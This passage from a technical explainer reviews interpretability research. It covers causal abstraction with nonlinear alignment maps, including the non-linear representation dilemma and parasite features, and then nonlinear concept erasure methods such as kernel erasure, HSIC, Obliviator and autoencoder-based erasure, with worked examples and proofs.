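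The definition doesn't say what kind of invertible map to use. Researchers who use the activations as they are assume that each variable has its own neurons, while those who rotate them assume that each variable has its own directions. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens without such an assumption.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, in this input-based sense, under five assumptions:

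1. The possible inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer and for every possible answer, some activation makes the network prefer that answer to all others, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
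5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

Because of the fifth assumption, "any algorithm" means any account of how the network reaches its answers, so the theorem doesn't let us describe a network that adds as one that multiplies.

A toy version of the network above shows how the proof works. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the activation is (x₁ + 2x₂, 0), so the four possible inputs give (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The later layers output "true" if the first entry is above 2.5, and ignore the second entry.

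Let the alignment map send each of these activations (n, 0) to the new coordinates (n, n), and let the first coordinate stand for v. If the source input is (1, 1), with n = 3, and the base input is (0, 1), with n = 2, copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (3, 2). No ordinary run produces this pair, because the two coordinates would be equal. We can therefore match (3, 2) to any unused activation.

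If v is supposed to store the first input, the algorithm now answers "true", so we match (3, 2) to the activation (3, 1). If v is supposed to store the second input, the algorithm still answers "false", so we match (3, 2) to (0, 1). There are only twelve mixed pairs, and each answer has enough unused activations to match them. We can therefore reach 100% interchange accuracy for both hypotheses with the same network.

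The network contributes almost nothing to this result. Each mixed pair identifies the source and the base, the alignment map contains a table of what the algorithm would answer for them, and the later layers only read out that answer.

The full proof uses the same construction at every layer that holds a variable. Each new coordinate identifies the whole activation. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many mixed combinations, while each answer has uncountably many suitable activations, because a small enough change to an activation that gives an answer by a clear margin doesn't alter the answer. The map can therefore send each combination to its own suitable activation.

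The proof does not guarantee that the map is continuous, so the map could send neighbouring activations far apart. Requiring smoothness would not remove the problem, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible map can take any finite list of distinct points to any other such list of the same length, which is enough for the toy example.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption because they consist of finitely many tokens or pixel values. The fourth assumption is mild when the network is large and the algorithm is simple.

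Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two prompts almost never share a last-token activation. "Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs. Their result supports the assumption that different inputs give different activations, which looks more doubtful because attention and normalisation seem likely to lose information. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and finitely many steps of gradient descent, much like Mishra and colleagues' theorem on steered activations.

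To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had one weight w and gave the activations w and w² for two prompts, the activations would coincide only at w = 0 and w = 1. A random weight has zero probability of equaling either value. The researchers show that the function isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the weights into the set where the activations coincide.

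They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but with rounding, different prompts can have the same last-token activation. Suppose that activation has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more 3,900-token prompts than possible activations, and some of those prompts must share one. This argument doesn't apply to the activations of all tokens taken together, which is the case covered by Sutter and colleagues' own proof of injectivity for untrained transformers.

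The third assumption can fail when a model has many more tokens than dimensions. For example, if one token's weight vector is the average of several others, its score is the average of their scores and can never be the highest. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in practice. The assumption is also easier to satisfy in tasks with only two possible answers, such as those in their experiments.

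The fifth assumption matters only for runs whose coordinates the intervention leaves unchanged. In those runs, the alignment map and its inverse cancel, and the network gives its ordinary answer. When the intervention mixes coordinates from two different inputs, the map can supply the answer even if the network can't solve the task. The idea can therefore also work on untrained networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

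### Perfect matches in untrained networks

A proof that the map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this by running Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search with three types of map: the original neurons, rotations, and RevNets, which are invertible networks built from coupling blocks. They measured accuracy mainly on interventions held out from training.

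Their main task was hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues had used. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. With rotations, the match to the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer keeps the two checks separate there. But that conclusion depended on the choice of map, because with a ten-layer RevNet the match was nearly perfect at every layer.

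The researchers then ran the search on networks with random weights. In the best of five runs, the most flexible RevNet reached over 80% interchange accuracy in the first layer, although the untrained network had learned nothing about equality. Guessing would give about 50%. As they trained the network, simpler maps also reached high accuracy.

The result was starker with Pythia language models of 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the bar. Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the RevNet maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

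The largest model learned to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect match at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer RevNets reached a perfect match only as training progressed. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model and found no match in one of them, even though the model had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

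### A network with a known algorithm

These tests can't show which algorithm a trained network really uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore built networks for which they knew the answer. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

is true, where A, B and C each say whether a different pair of objects is equal. One algorithm first computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

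The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, placing the intermediate variables in known neurons in the second layer. They then searched for both algorithms in both networks. The table gives the best interchange accuracy from ten runs at that layer.

| Algorithm the network learned | Map | Match to the learned algorithm | Match to the other algorithm |
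|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | rotation | perfect | about 75% |
| "A and B", "B and C" | RevNet | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| B, "A or C" | rotation | perfect | about 65% |
| B, "A or C" | RevNet | perfect | perfect |

The RevNet results are probably the strongest practical evidence for the dilemma. Someone who tested only one algorithm with a RevNet would have concluded that the network used that algorithm, whether or not it did.

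### One coordinate, many edits

Even when a coordinate has the right meaning, the effect of editing it depends on what the other coordinates are. The parabola map (x, y − x²) and the identity map (x, y) have the same first coordinate, but raising it by 1 moves the point (1, 1) to (2, 4) under the parabola map and to (2, 1) under the identity map.

An interchange test can distinguish the two maps only if the later layers respond to y. If the model answers "yes" whenever y is above 3, only the parabola edit changes its answer. If it answers "yes" whenever x is above 1.5, both edits change its answer, and no test of the output can distinguish the maps.

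In that second case, any function g(x) could replace x². The edit would then add g(x + 1) − g(x) to y, and the output would be the same as before. The steering vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath studied have a milder version of this problem. For them, the only unknown is a number c, the multiple of an ineffective direction added to a fixed vector, rather than the whole function that is unknown with a nonlinear map.

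### Testing on new inputs

One objection is that a map that has memorised a table should fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept that their theorem does not guarantee that training will find the map or that the map will work on new data. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

One of their experiments supports this reply. In the main language-model test, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested with different names, they found no good match for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet still gave a perfect match to the algorithm, and the rotation gave a reasonably good one. The match in the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on the particular names, unlike the match in the trained model.

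But testing on new inputs doesn't always expose a false match. In the equality tasks, the objects are random vectors, so practically every test object is new. The map still reached over 80% on an untrained network and matched trained networks to algorithms they hadn't learned. A flexible map may learn to compute part of the hypothesis itself instead of memorising a table. A small network can learn to decide whether two vectors are equal, and what it learns can work just as well on new vectors.

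Success on new inputs is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The most informative tests probably change something a map could use as a shortcut, such as the names.

### Limiting the map

If flexible maps cause false matches, we could allow only simple ones. Results from the networks with known algorithms support this restriction. With rotations, the learned algorithm scored perfectly and the other scored much lower. However, the researchers had trained those networks to keep the variables on separate neurons, which is the easiest case for a rotation.

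A rotation can also miss variables that the model uses. Suppose a model stores one fact in the size of x and another in its sign, and later layers use both. Copying x from another input changes both facts together, and rotating the space can't separate them. Someone who searched only rotations would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't store the facts separately.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A strict limit on the map misses variables with nonlinear representations, but without a limit every hypothesis passes. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between. Rotations followed the language model's performance more closely than RevNets did, so they lean towards linear representations, though they say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes achieved a higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the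 task, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task.

Researchers faced the same problem with probes, where a powerful classifier can learn to predict a concept that the model doesn't use. They proposed reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never settled. Reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity would still be useful for alignment maps. For the 410-million-parameter model, it would show that the untrained network needs a deep RevNet, while a shallow one is enough for the trained network.

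The hypothesis that the hierarchical equality network stores the first object itself failed even with a RevNet. Its accuracy stayed around 50% for all three types of map. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a perfect map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the hypothesis failed.

All 1.28 million random inputs gave different activations, so the network hadn't merged any of them, but it had made some differences very small. Between inputs that agreed on whether each pair was equal, the smallest distance found fell from 0.085 before the first layer to 0.0006 after it, a factor of about 150. Between inputs that disagreed, it fell only from 0.16 to 0.011, a factor of about 15.

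A RevNet reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when trained on 1,000 interventions, but at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million. The researchers conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to separate such close activations. This is encouraging for limits on complexity, because the limited map failed on information the network had nearly discarded. But the limit came from the RevNet they happened to use, and a larger one might have succeeded.

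### Linear maps also find false matches

The earlier example of reading from one entry and writing to another showed that rotations are not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that a model actually uses for something else. It defines a parasite feature as a false variable made by combining a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

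General linear maps make such combinations easier than rotations do. If we copy one coordinate of an invertible linear map from a source to a base, the base activation becomes

h_base + [q · (h_source − h_base)] p,

where q is the direction that supplies the value, p is the direction of the edit, and q · p = 1. For a rotation, q and p have to be the same, but a general linear map can use different ones.

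Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one. The second is always −1 after a singular subject, and it controls the next verb. The model produces "is" when this entry is negative and "are" when it is positive. Then "The man next to the counter" has activation (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −1).

If q = (1, 0) and p = (1, 1), copying the coordinate from the woman's sentence to the man's adds 2 × (1, 1). The result is (1, 1), which changes the verb to "are". The test therefore suggests that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, even though the model always uses "is" after "woman".

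The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, and another must switch the output once the activation has moved far enough along it. Each group's spread must also be small compared with its distance from the switching point, so that copying between members of the same group doesn't change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

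The researchers tried the gender example on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, and copied one of those coordinates. This had a strong effect on whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb. Rotations alone had some effect, but a less consistent one.

The hypothesis that gender controls verb number in English is implausible, so they also tested a plausible one. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries 1 from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores this carry, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, they found coordinates that produced the expected change, but two further tests suggested that the model didn't use these coordinates for addition.

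The researchers first deleted the two-dimensional plane that contained these coordinates. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than for a random plane, but far smaller than we would expect if the model needed this plane to carry digits. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

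The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane and recorded the outputs. Activations from problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed when activations moved along the other diagonal. For a genuine feature, ordinary activations should already lie in the region that produces their own output. The researchers found this pattern when they repeated the test for subject–verb agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb.

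Checking where ordinary activations lie is useful because it doesn't depend on interchange accuracy. It also needs only two coordinates, which a person can plot. The check would be much harder with a many-layered nonlinear map that spreads a variable over hundreds of coordinates.

### Comparing with a random network

Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much a map achieves by itself. The eight-layer RevNet's perfect match to the trained 410-million-parameter model is uninformative, because the RevNet also matches the untrained model. The rotation's match is more informative, because rotations came close to perfect only after the model was trained. The same control would be useful for Kim's nonlinear map, which succeeded at middle layers where a linear one failed. That success would be stronger evidence about the language model if an equally flexible map failed on an untrained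 one.

One possible rule is to use the most flexible map that still fails on an untrained network, but untrained networks sometimes score higher than trained ones. The fully trained Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters had lower interchange accuracy than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models bunch together in similar directions, which makes information harder for the map to access. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's could therefore give a negative number, which would be hard to interpret.

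The control also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both match a trained network better than an untrained one. In the task with known algorithms, RevNets often scored above 80% on untrained networks but nearly perfectly on trained networks for both algorithms, so the wrong algorithm would pass the control. A parasite feature would probably pass too, since it depends on directions the model acquired in training. The control is good at detecting matches that come from the map alone, but not false combinations of things the model has learned.

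### Assumptions that pin down the features

One can also add assumptions under which the data determine the features, instead of limiting the map's complexity. Identifiability theory studies when this is possible. Some properties of the features, such as their order, usually remain undetermined, and one has to show that this ambiguity is harmless.

In language models, a concept may need several coordinates. Some results therefore establish only block identifiability, which determines each block of coordinates but not the individual coordinates within it. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask whether block identifiability is enough for causal abstraction.

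They start with an algorithm that is already a causal abstraction of the representation, with each variable in its own block of coordinates, and consider interventions that replace whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every such abstraction if and only if it transforms each block separately and then, at most, reorders the coordinates. After any reordering, one must keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable.

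Their example uses two bits, x₁ and x₂, each representing one variable. Let the new coordinates be y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, so the edit no longer replaces a coordinate with a fixed value. Recovering x₁ requires both new coordinates, so the two variables no longer have separate blocks.

Mixing blocks doesn't break every abstraction. Suppose a variable records only whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and we flip both bits whenever a third bit from another block is 1. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so the variable keeps its value. The theorem is about which changes preserve abstractions for every possible algorithm, so a change can fail that test and still be harmless for the algorithm we care about.

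The theorem is also relevant to the two maps that shared a first coordinate. If x and y are separate blocks, replacing y with y − x² mixes them, so a result that identified the blocks would rule out one of the maps. The choice between the maps would then follow from the theorem's assumptions, even though the network's output may be consistent with both.

Those assumptions are demanding. Independent subspace analysis, one family of results, requires the blocks to be statistically independent, but concepts in text often aren't. For example, formal texts may be longer, and certain topics attract more toxic language. Zaghw and colleagues' experiment was small and synthetic. They transferred edits between two separately trained autoencoders and approximately preserved the intended effects. Their theorem also assumes the causal abstraction holds, so it doesn't show that a language model uses the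 blocks.

Even if all the assumptions held, they would support copying a block more than shifting it. Suppose one model's block contains the number x and another's contains x³. Copying the block from an input where x = 2 gives x = 2 in both models, since the second model copies the value 8. But adding 1 to a block that starts at 1 gives x = 2 in the first model and about x = 1.26 in the second. Block identifiability allows both ways of encoding x, so copying a value from another input can have the same meaning in both models, but a steering strength of 1 does not.

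## Nonlinear erasure and conversion with proofs

A flexible map can match almost any hypothesis about what a coordinate means. Erasure avoids this problem because its success depends only on whether a predictor can still recover the concept, so the coordinates don't have to mean anything.

LEACE prevents linear predictors from recovering a concept from the edited activations. *Nonlinear guardedness* extends this to all predictors. It requires the edited activations to be statistically independent of the concept, meaning that they have the same distribution for every value of the concept. Later layers then can't rebuild the concept from the edited activations, whereas a layer that computes |x| can recover a concept that is only linearly guarded.

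### Erasing with one kernel

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) apply linear erasure to a kernel's nonlinear features. They set this up as a game in which a classifier is trained to predict the concept from the features, while a projection removes the one direction that would help the classifier most. To get around the pre-image problem, which Curveball also faces, they then train a small neural network to produce activations whose features resemble the projected ones.

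They tested the method on GloVe word vectors labeled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, classifiers predicted the label with over 99% accuracy for every kernel. Afterward, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75% accuracy, depending on the kernel.

This protection didn't extend to other kernels. When the eraser used a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier scored 59% with the eraser's settings but 98% with different ones. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that exhaustive erasure of a nonlinear concept was still an open problem.

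The equal-means theorem helps explain the failure. Linear erasure in a feature space equalises the class averages of the features, which stops only predictors that are linear in those features. In the earlier example with one class at ±1 and the other at 0 and ±√2, x and x² have the same averages in both classes, so a polynomial kernel of degree 2 cannot distinguish them. But x⁴ averages 1 in the first class and 2 in the second, so a kernel of degree 4 can.

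The method did little damage to other information. On BERT representations of short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 76.9% to 74.2% after the edit. But the same kind of edit had left gender almost fully recoverable from the word vectors, so these figures don't measure how much other information complete erasure would damage.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

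Kernels can also measure how much an edited activation still depends on the concept. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) does this by adding up the squared covariances between every feature of the activation and every feature of the concept. Given n samples, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²,

where K contains the kernel value for each pair of activations, L contains the kernel value for each pair of concept labels, and H subtracts averages.

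A Gaussian kernel, such as k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), has infinitely many features. They are rich enough that HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. Kernels with this property are called characteristic.

In the earlier example, class 0 is at ±1 and class 1 is at ±3. The activation has zero covariance with the class, so a linear measure does not detect the dependence. Suppose the label kernel is 1 for two points in the same class and 0 otherwise. For two equally common classes, HSIC is a quarter of the gap between the average similarity within classes and the average similarity across them. With the Gaussian kernel above, these averages are 0.53 and 0.07, so HSIC is 0.12. Moving the points at ±3 to ±1, as MiMiC does, reduces HSIC to zero.

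A small HSIC doesn't always mean little dependence. Dividing all four activations by 10 loses no information, but it lowers HSIC from 0.12 to about 0.0006, because all the points are now similar under the kernel. An eraser could therefore lower HSIC just by shrinking its output. The two methods below prevent this by normalising their outputs before measuring HSIC.

### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains an eraser to minimise HSIC directly. Unlike the 2022 method, it applies the kernel to the eraser's output, so it also penalises patterns an attacker could find by transforming that output further.

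Minimising HSIC with the concept alone would allow the eraser to delete everything, so the loss also rewards a high HSIC with the original representation. If labels are available for a task such as predicting professions, the loss can reward dependence on those too. Obliviator then repeats two steps:

1. Train a small network, the encoder, on this loss for a few dozen passes.
2. Find functions of its output that covary strongly with the information to keep but have no covariance with the concept's features. The values of these functions become the input for the next round.

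When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without the second step, the accuracy of predicting gender fell at first but levelled off before erasure was complete. With repeated rounds, the strongest of their ten classifiers came close to the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. On unmodified BERT representations, the best earlier method left accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above that level, depending on the dataset.

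One of their tests shows that a failed attack can be misleading. After erasure with a single deep encoder, neural networks predicted gender at chance, but a support vector machine, another type of nonlinear classifier, scored about 80%. When the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The erased representation still contained the information, but the networks had failed to learn to use it.

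They therefore also checked whether a network with five hidden layers could fit its training data. By the end of Obliviator's erasure, even the network's training accuracy was close to chance. This is better evidence of erasure than a low test score, but it isn't a proof, and they say a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure is still an open problem.

### The cost of erasing a correlated concept

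Erasure reduces task accuracy more when the concept is associated with the task. Akbari and colleagues measured this on tweets labelled for sentiment and race, using dialect (African-American English or Standard American English) as a rough proxy for race. They varied how strongly sentiment and race were associated. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives the accuracy of predicting sentiment as erasure lowers the accuracy of predicting race.

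| African-American English among happy tweets | No erasure | Race accuracy 75% | Race accuracy 65% | Race accuracy 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 74.7 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 70.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 |

Nearly complete erasure loses less than one point when there is no association, but almost 15 in the most skewed version. Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which bias the HSIC estimate.

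But some of the accuracy loss is unavoidable even with a perfect estimate. Suppose happy and sad tweets are equally common. In the most skewed version, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy, compared with 20% of those in Standard American English. A prediction that is independent of race must be "happy" for the same share q of both groups. It is wrong for at least 80% − q of the first group and q − 20% of the second, which averages 30%. No classifier can therefore exceed 70% accuracy on such tweets after complete erasure. The same calculation gives limits of 80% and 90% for the two milder skews. The measured accuracies are well below these limits, so imperfect estimation or training may explain part of the loss.

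### How much information can remain

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a more general limit in terms of entropy. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X, and H(X|C) is the number still needed by someone who knows C. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z provides about X. If the erased version Z is independent of the concept C, then

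I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|C).

In the example with activations at ±1 and ±3, identifying an activation takes two bits, one for the class and one for the sign. Complete erasure can preserve at most one bit, and replacing each activation with its sign preserves exactly one.

The limit isn't always reachable, as the paper points out. Suppose class 0 has two equally likely activations, while class 1 has one with probability 90% and one with 10%. A deterministic edit that erases the class has to give each output the same probability in both classes. No combination of 90% and 10% makes 50%, so the edit has to send all four activations to the same point, which keeps no information even though the limit is 0.73 bits.

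### An autoencoder with the concept as an input

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) makes this limit reachable by assuming that every activation X is f(U, C), where C is the concept and U is everything else. It also assumes that U and C are independent and that f never sends two different pairs to the same activation. In the four-point example, U is the sign and C determines whether the size is 1 or 3. Because U has the same distribution in every class, a class split 50–50 can't occur alongside one split 90–10.

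U is unobserved, so the method trains an autoencoder to find a substitute. The encoder e maps an activation x to a code z = e(x), and the decoder d reconstructs x from z and the concept label c. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

The loss has two terms:

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

The reconstruction term preserves information and the HSIC term removes the concept, with λ setting the balance between them. After training, the code is the erased representation. To convert an activation x to another concept value c′, one computes d(e(x), c′). For example, if the code is the sign, converting +1 from class 0 to class 1 gives +3.

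### Why the two terms are enough

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns an autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly and whose code is independent of the concept. It concludes that

I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U).

The proof has three steps:

1. Z is a function of X, so also knowing C tells us nothing more about Z. The information that X provides about Z is therefore the same as the information that X and C provide together.
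2. Z is independent of C, so all of this information must come from X once C is known. It equals H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C).
3. The decoder recovers X exactly from Z and C, so H(X|Z,C) is zero and H(X|C) remains. Once C is known, X and U determine each other, and U is independent of C, so this equals H(U).

Simai and colleagues call such an autoencoder perfectly nonlinearly guarded, meaning that its code is independent of the concept and holds as much information about X as any deterministic, independent code can. The theorem therefore guarantees both complete erasure and maximum preservation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* had already given the upper limit and stated that a code reaches it when H(X|Z,C) is zero. Simai and colleagues turn that condition into a training objective.

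The theorem also suggests why reconstruction might preserve more information than rewarding a high HSIC, as Obliviator does. Dividing the activations by 10 changed HSIC by a factor of about 200 without changing the information in them. A high HSIC can therefore reflect how well the code's arrangement suits the kernel, while perfect reconstruction requires the code to retain everything except the concept.

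### When reconstruction is imperfect

Real autoencoders make errors, so Simai and colleagues also prove a bound on how much of U is lost. They assume that, for a known concept value, U is a function of the activation that stretches distances by a factor of at most L. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, one can estimate U from the code and the concept with an average squared error of at most L²ε.

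For example, if activations contain U at a tenth of its natural scale, L is 10, and a reconstruction error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in U. We can't compute the bound for a language model because we don't know U or L. A small reconstruction error could still destroy an important detail if that detail barely changes the activation.

The bound doesn't assume that the code is independent of the concept, so it guarantees preservation but not erasure. The paper has no matching bound on how well an attacker could predict the concept when HSIC is small but not zero.

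### Results on biographies

The main test is to erase gender while keeping profession in Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies with 28 professions and two genders. Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.7% accuracy. The table compares profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels. Simai and colleagues' method doesn't use these labels.

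| Representations | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession, unedited | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | – | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% | about 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder keeps much more profession accuracy than Obliviator, about 18 points more when Obliviator doesn't use profession labels and 13 more when it does. The Llama result involves less erasure, since gender accuracy is still nine points above that of always guessing the majority gender. Simai and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

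Other types of classifier weren't much better at predicting gender from the BERT codes, scoring between 54.3% and 56.8%. But on a balanced dataset of tweets, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence without a classifier, on the two tweet datasets. They computed HSIC on held-out data, then shuffled the concept labels 500 times to estimate the values expected by chance. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never rejected independence. With samples of 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other. If the codes were independent of race, we would expect about one rejection in 20. The erasure was still substantial, with HSIC reduced by a factor of at least 67 relative to the original representations. But these codes don't meet the condition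 of Theorem 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

### When the concept isn't independent of everything else

Theorem 1 assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the activation. If "everything else" includes profession, the assumption is false for Bias in Bios, where some professions have more women and others more men. Complete erasure then has to remove some information about profession, for the same reason that it removed sentiment from the skewed tweets. This unavoidable loss probably explains part of the drop from 80.5% to about 74% on BERT.

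One can often satisfy the assumption formally by choosing a different U. Suppose an activation contains a person's gender and a score, and people who score above 5 are surgeons and the rest are nurses. Women's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, and men's from 4 to 10. Let U be the person's score percentile among people of the same gender. U is independent of gender, and the two together determine the activation, so the theorem's assumptions hold.

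But a woman at the 50th percentile has a score of 3 and is a nurse, while a man at the same percentile has a score of 7 and is a surgeon. An edit that changes gender and keeps U exactly would turn the nurse into a surgeon. The theorem guarantees only that some independent U is preserved, and that U may not be the information we wanted to keep.

Even complete independence doesn't protect gender from someone who knows the profession. Suppose there are two professions with different shares of women, and the code is independent of gender overall. If it were also independent of gender within each profession, each gender's codes would be a mixture of the same two distributions, one per profession, in different proportions. Overall independence requires these mixtures to be equal, which is possible only if the two distributions are equal. The code would then contain nothing about profession. This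 extends the trade-off that He and colleagues proved for linear guarding, at least for tasks with two classes.

Simai and colleagues simulated a U with three coordinates and varied how strongly the concept depended on the first. Their classifier's accuracy on the concept stayed near chance throughout. The code kept the other two coordinates almost perfectly, but kept less of the first as the dependence grew. This is roughly how an ideal eraser would behave, although real activations don't divide so neatly into dependent and independent coordinates.

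### A perfect code that converts wrongly

Conversion requires more than erasure. In the four-point example, let U be 1 for a positive activation and 0 for a negative one, and let C be the class. Both are fair bits. The code Z = U xor C is 1 when U and C differ and 0 when they are equal.

| Activation | U | C | Z | Converted to the other class | Correct conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
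| +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | +3 |
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| +3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In each class, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is independent of C. The decoder can recover U by computing Z xor C, so reconstruction is perfect. Both terms of the loss are zero, and Theorem 1 holds. But every conversion flips the sign, because the decoder combines the old code with the new class. If U recorded whether a sentence was a question, changing the concept would also turn every question into a statement and vice versa.

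Corollary 3 rules this out by also assuming that any rearrangement that moves at least one of U's values changes U's distribution. A fair bit fails this condition, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves its distribution unchanged. A bit that is 1 with probability 70% meets it. With that bit as U, the xor code is 1 with probability 70% in class 0 and 30% in class 1, so it is no longer independent of the class.

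With this assumption, perfect reconstruction and independence guarantee that d(e(f(u, c)), c′) = f(u, c′) for every u that occurs, so the conversion changes only the concept. Simai and colleagues prove this by comparing the codes that the encoder assigns to the values of U in each class. Perfect reconstruction means that different values get different codes, and independence means that the codes have the same distribution in every class. Encoding U as in one class and decoding it as in another therefore rearranges U's values without changing their distribution. By assumption, the only such rearrangement leaves every value where it is, so the encoder gives each value the same code in both classes.

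### Continuous activations

Simai and colleagues describe the extra assumption as mild and state the result only for discrete U. For a discrete variable, it is enough that all the values have different probabilities. But no continuous one-dimensional variable can satisfy it. If F(u) is the share of the distribution below u, the map

u → F⁻¹(1 − F(u))

swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, the 20th with the 80th, and so on. It preserves the distribution, because 1 − F(U) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 just as F(U) is.

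This works even for asymmetric distributions. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the map becomes u → −ln(1 − e⁻ᵘ), which swaps 0.105 and 2.303. An encoder could use U as the code in one class and the swapped version in another. The decoder, which receives the class, could undo the swap perfectly. Converting from one class to the other would then turn 0.105 into 2.303.

The same swap works in higher dimensions if U has a probability density. We apply it to one coordinate, using that coordinate's conditional distribution given the others. So Corollary 3 can't be extended to such variables just by replacing "discrete" with "continuous". An extension would need a different assumption, perhaps one that limits how differently the encoder can treat activations from different classes.

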